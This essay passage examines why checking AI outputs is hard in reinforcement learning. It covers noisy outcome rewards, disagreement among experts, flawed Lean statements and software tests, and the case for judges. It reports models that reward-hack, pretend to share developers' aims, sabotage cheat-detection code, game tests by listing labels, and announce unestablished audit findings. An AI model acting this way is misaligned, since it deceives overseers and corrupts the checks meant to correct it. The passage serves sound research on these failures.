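In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic taught a model about ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on real coding tasks from Anthropic's training that were open to such cheating. The model learned to cheat, as expected. It also began to cooperate with malicious users and to pretend to share its developers' aims, though no reward had encouraged either behavior. When the researchers asked it to help write code for detecting cheating, it tried to sabotage the work in 12 percent of cases.

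Safety training on ordinary chat prompts made this model behave well in chats, but the model kept misbehaving when it worked as an agent with tools. A developer who graded only the chats would have thought the problem was solved. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable prevented most of the wider misbehaviour, although the model still cheated. The wider misbehaviour therefore depends on something besides the cheating, which was all that the test results recorded. The experiment shows that this can happen but not how often it does, because the researchers described the cheats in advance and chose tasks where they would work.

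### What happens after the response

The quality that matters in a lot of advice is its effect. Suppose a tenant asks a model to write to a landlord who won't return a deposit. A grader can assess whether the letter is clear and gets the law right, but not whether it will get the deposit back, because that is the landlord's decision.

Developers could base the reward on whether the tenant gets the deposit back. Suppose that a good letter succeeds 60 percent of the time and a mediocre one 50 percent. A reward of 1 for each returned deposit then gives a J of 0.1. Under Rad and colleagues' theory of random errors, training would still move in the right direction, but with a tenth of the signal that a perfect grader would provide. A standard statistical test would need about 390 letters of each kind to tell them apart reliably, and each letter would need a real tenant and a real landlord.

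Consequences are therefore a noisy but fairly trustworthy source of reward, and the main obstacle is the cost of collecting them. They are also only a proxy for quality, since a letter that threatened the landlord with invented penalties might get the most deposits back.

Delay makes checking much harder. If each of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's 10,400 training steps included a three-month wait to see whether advice had worked, the run would take 2,600 years. Running more conversations at once wouldn't shorten it, because the responses at each step come from the policy that the previous step produced.

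Developers therefore turn to signals that arrive early, such as a thumbs-up, but OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o shows how far those can depart from a user's interests. Developers could also train a model on records of past advice and its results to predict the long-term effect of a new reply. This could be useful, but they would again be training the policy against a learned score. The records would also contain mostly ordinary advice, so they would provide little evidence about the strange replies a policy might discover.

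### When informed people disagree

A relative of a dying patient asks a model what to expect. Suppose 60 percent of physicians would want the reply to give a frank prognosis at once, while 40 percent would want it to ask first how much the relative wants to know. If a physician drawn at random grades each response, frank replies average a reward of 0.6 and replies that ask first average 0.4.

Under GRPO, the frank replies therefore become more common. They still earn 0.6, and the careful ones 0.4, when 90 percent of replies are frank, so the shift continues until nearly all of them are. Unless a penalty for drifting limits the shift, a 60–40 split among physicians becomes nearly 100–0 in the policy. A majority vote of a large panel would speed this up, because the frank replies would then earn 1 almost every time.

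Better judges can't remove this obstacle, because there is no missing fact for them to find. Someone has to choose a standard or decide that the model should adapt to the person asking. When that choice is hidden in a label such as "harmful" or "benign", it appears in the training data as a fact about the prompt. Mu and colleagues' written policy at least let people read such choices and object to them.

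### What was written and what was meant

Formal proof is the strictest kind of checking available. Proof assistants such as Lean are programs that accept a mathematical proof only if every step follows from the rules. But Gupta and Joshi point out that Lean certifies only that a proof establishes the formal statement. It does not check whether that statement expresses the problem somebody had in mind.

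Translating a statement into Lean can introduce small errors. Lean's natural numbers start at 0, so a theorem about "every natural number n below 0" is trivially true whatever it concludes, and a policy could earn full reward for proving it without doing any mathematics. Subtraction can cause the opposite error, making a true statement false. Lean defines 3 − 5 as 0 for natural numbers, so the claim that (n − 5) + 5 always equals n, which holds in ordinary arithmetic, is false when n is 3, and no policy can prove it.

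Such mistakes are common. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of five formal proof benchmarks that reported 4,833 flaws and confirmed 398 of them mechanically. The flaws made some tasks too easy and others impossible. Another system translated ordinary answers into formal statements and then tried to prove them, but only 84.5 percent of the answers it accepted were right.

The same gap exists in programming. SWE-bench Verified is a widely used set of real software repairs, each with tests. In 28.5 percent of sampled tasks, an automated attacker allowed repeated attempts found a repair that passed the tests but was known to be wrong. When language models tried to write better tests, 61.9 percent of the tests were defective and rejected the correct repair. In a third example, models had to find the general rule behind labelled examples, but the checker verified only the labels. Policies trained with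 RLVR learned to list the labels one by one, and one model did so on up to 74 percent of the hard tasks.

In these cases, somebody who reads the statement or the tests closely can usually find and fix the fault. A check for a request such as "make this report easier to read" is harder to fix, because its designers may have forgotten to require that the conclusions stay the same, and nobody can list everything they would have objected to. Rubrics that mostly reward things to include have the same problem.

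### The case for judging anyway

People train doctors, lawyers and cooks without overcoming any of these obstacles. An examiner can't see what a medical student believes, doesn't know the student's motives and won't wait thirty years to learn how the patients fared. Examiners also disagree. Human graders provide only fallible judgments of visible work, but these are informative enough that students still become better doctors.

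The argument is stronger because judging is often easier than producing, which Wei calls the asymmetry of verification. A judge can also have advantages that the policy lacks, such as a rubric, a reference answer or more time. In Goel and colleagues' work, a copy of the policy's starting model, given a rubric, judged research plans well enough for training to improve them. GPT-4.1 agrees with physicians about as well as physicians agree with each other, so using a physician as the judge instead might help little.

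A check can be useful without capturing the whole target. Damani and colleagues' confidence reward didn't measure the model's beliefs, yet it made the model's stated confidence far more informative. A hospital that wanted an assistant to admit uncertainty more often would value that improvement whether or not the assistant was sincere.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in June 2026 that easy repetition matters as much as checkability. The result of the letter to the landlord is checkable, since the deposit either arrives or doesn't, but nobody can send the same landlord ten thousand versions and start afresh each time, as one can run a program ten thousand times in a morning. On this view, part of the apparent resistance to checking is a shortage of places to practise, and a good simulation could supply them. The simulated landlord would itself be a kind of judge, though, and a policy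 could learn to exploit its quirks.

Repetition also undermines the comparison with examiners. A medical student faces an examiner a few dozen times, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero's graders marked about 5.3 million responses. An examiner's bias toward confident speakers does limited damage because each student has few chances to notice it. In training, the policy makes enough attempts to find such a weakness, and the reward then reinforces the responses that exploit it.

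This objection is weaker when the judging improves, as it did in an experiment at Anthropic. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to question other models and uncover hidden behaviour. When they scored each investigation separately, the auditor learned to produce alarming findings or announce conclusions it hadn't established. They then had a judge compare two investigations of the same model, and used models with no hidden behaviour for half of the training. The auditor's quality score rose to 72.7, above the 68.0 of the much larger Claude Opus 4.6, and it almost never raised a false alarm. However, the researchers had planted the hidden behaviour themselves, so they knew what a good auditor should find.

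A better judge helps most when it already has the evidence. It could recognise that water doesn't flush out warfarin, give no credit for a vague warning about bleeding, or notice that a theorem concerns no numbers. It can also forecast consequences and late effects better, but someone still has to collect real outcomes to test those forecasts. When people disagree about standards, it can apply one consistently only after they have chosen it.

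Reading a response more closely helps least with checking a model's beliefs and motives, because two models can write the same words for different reasons. Checking them takes other evidence, such as the model's internal activity or its behaviour when its beliefs are changed. This evidence is expensive to collect. For example, Højmark and colleagues trained 36 separate copies of each version of o3 to measure one tendency. A company can afford to do that for an occasional audit, but not to calculate the reward for every response.
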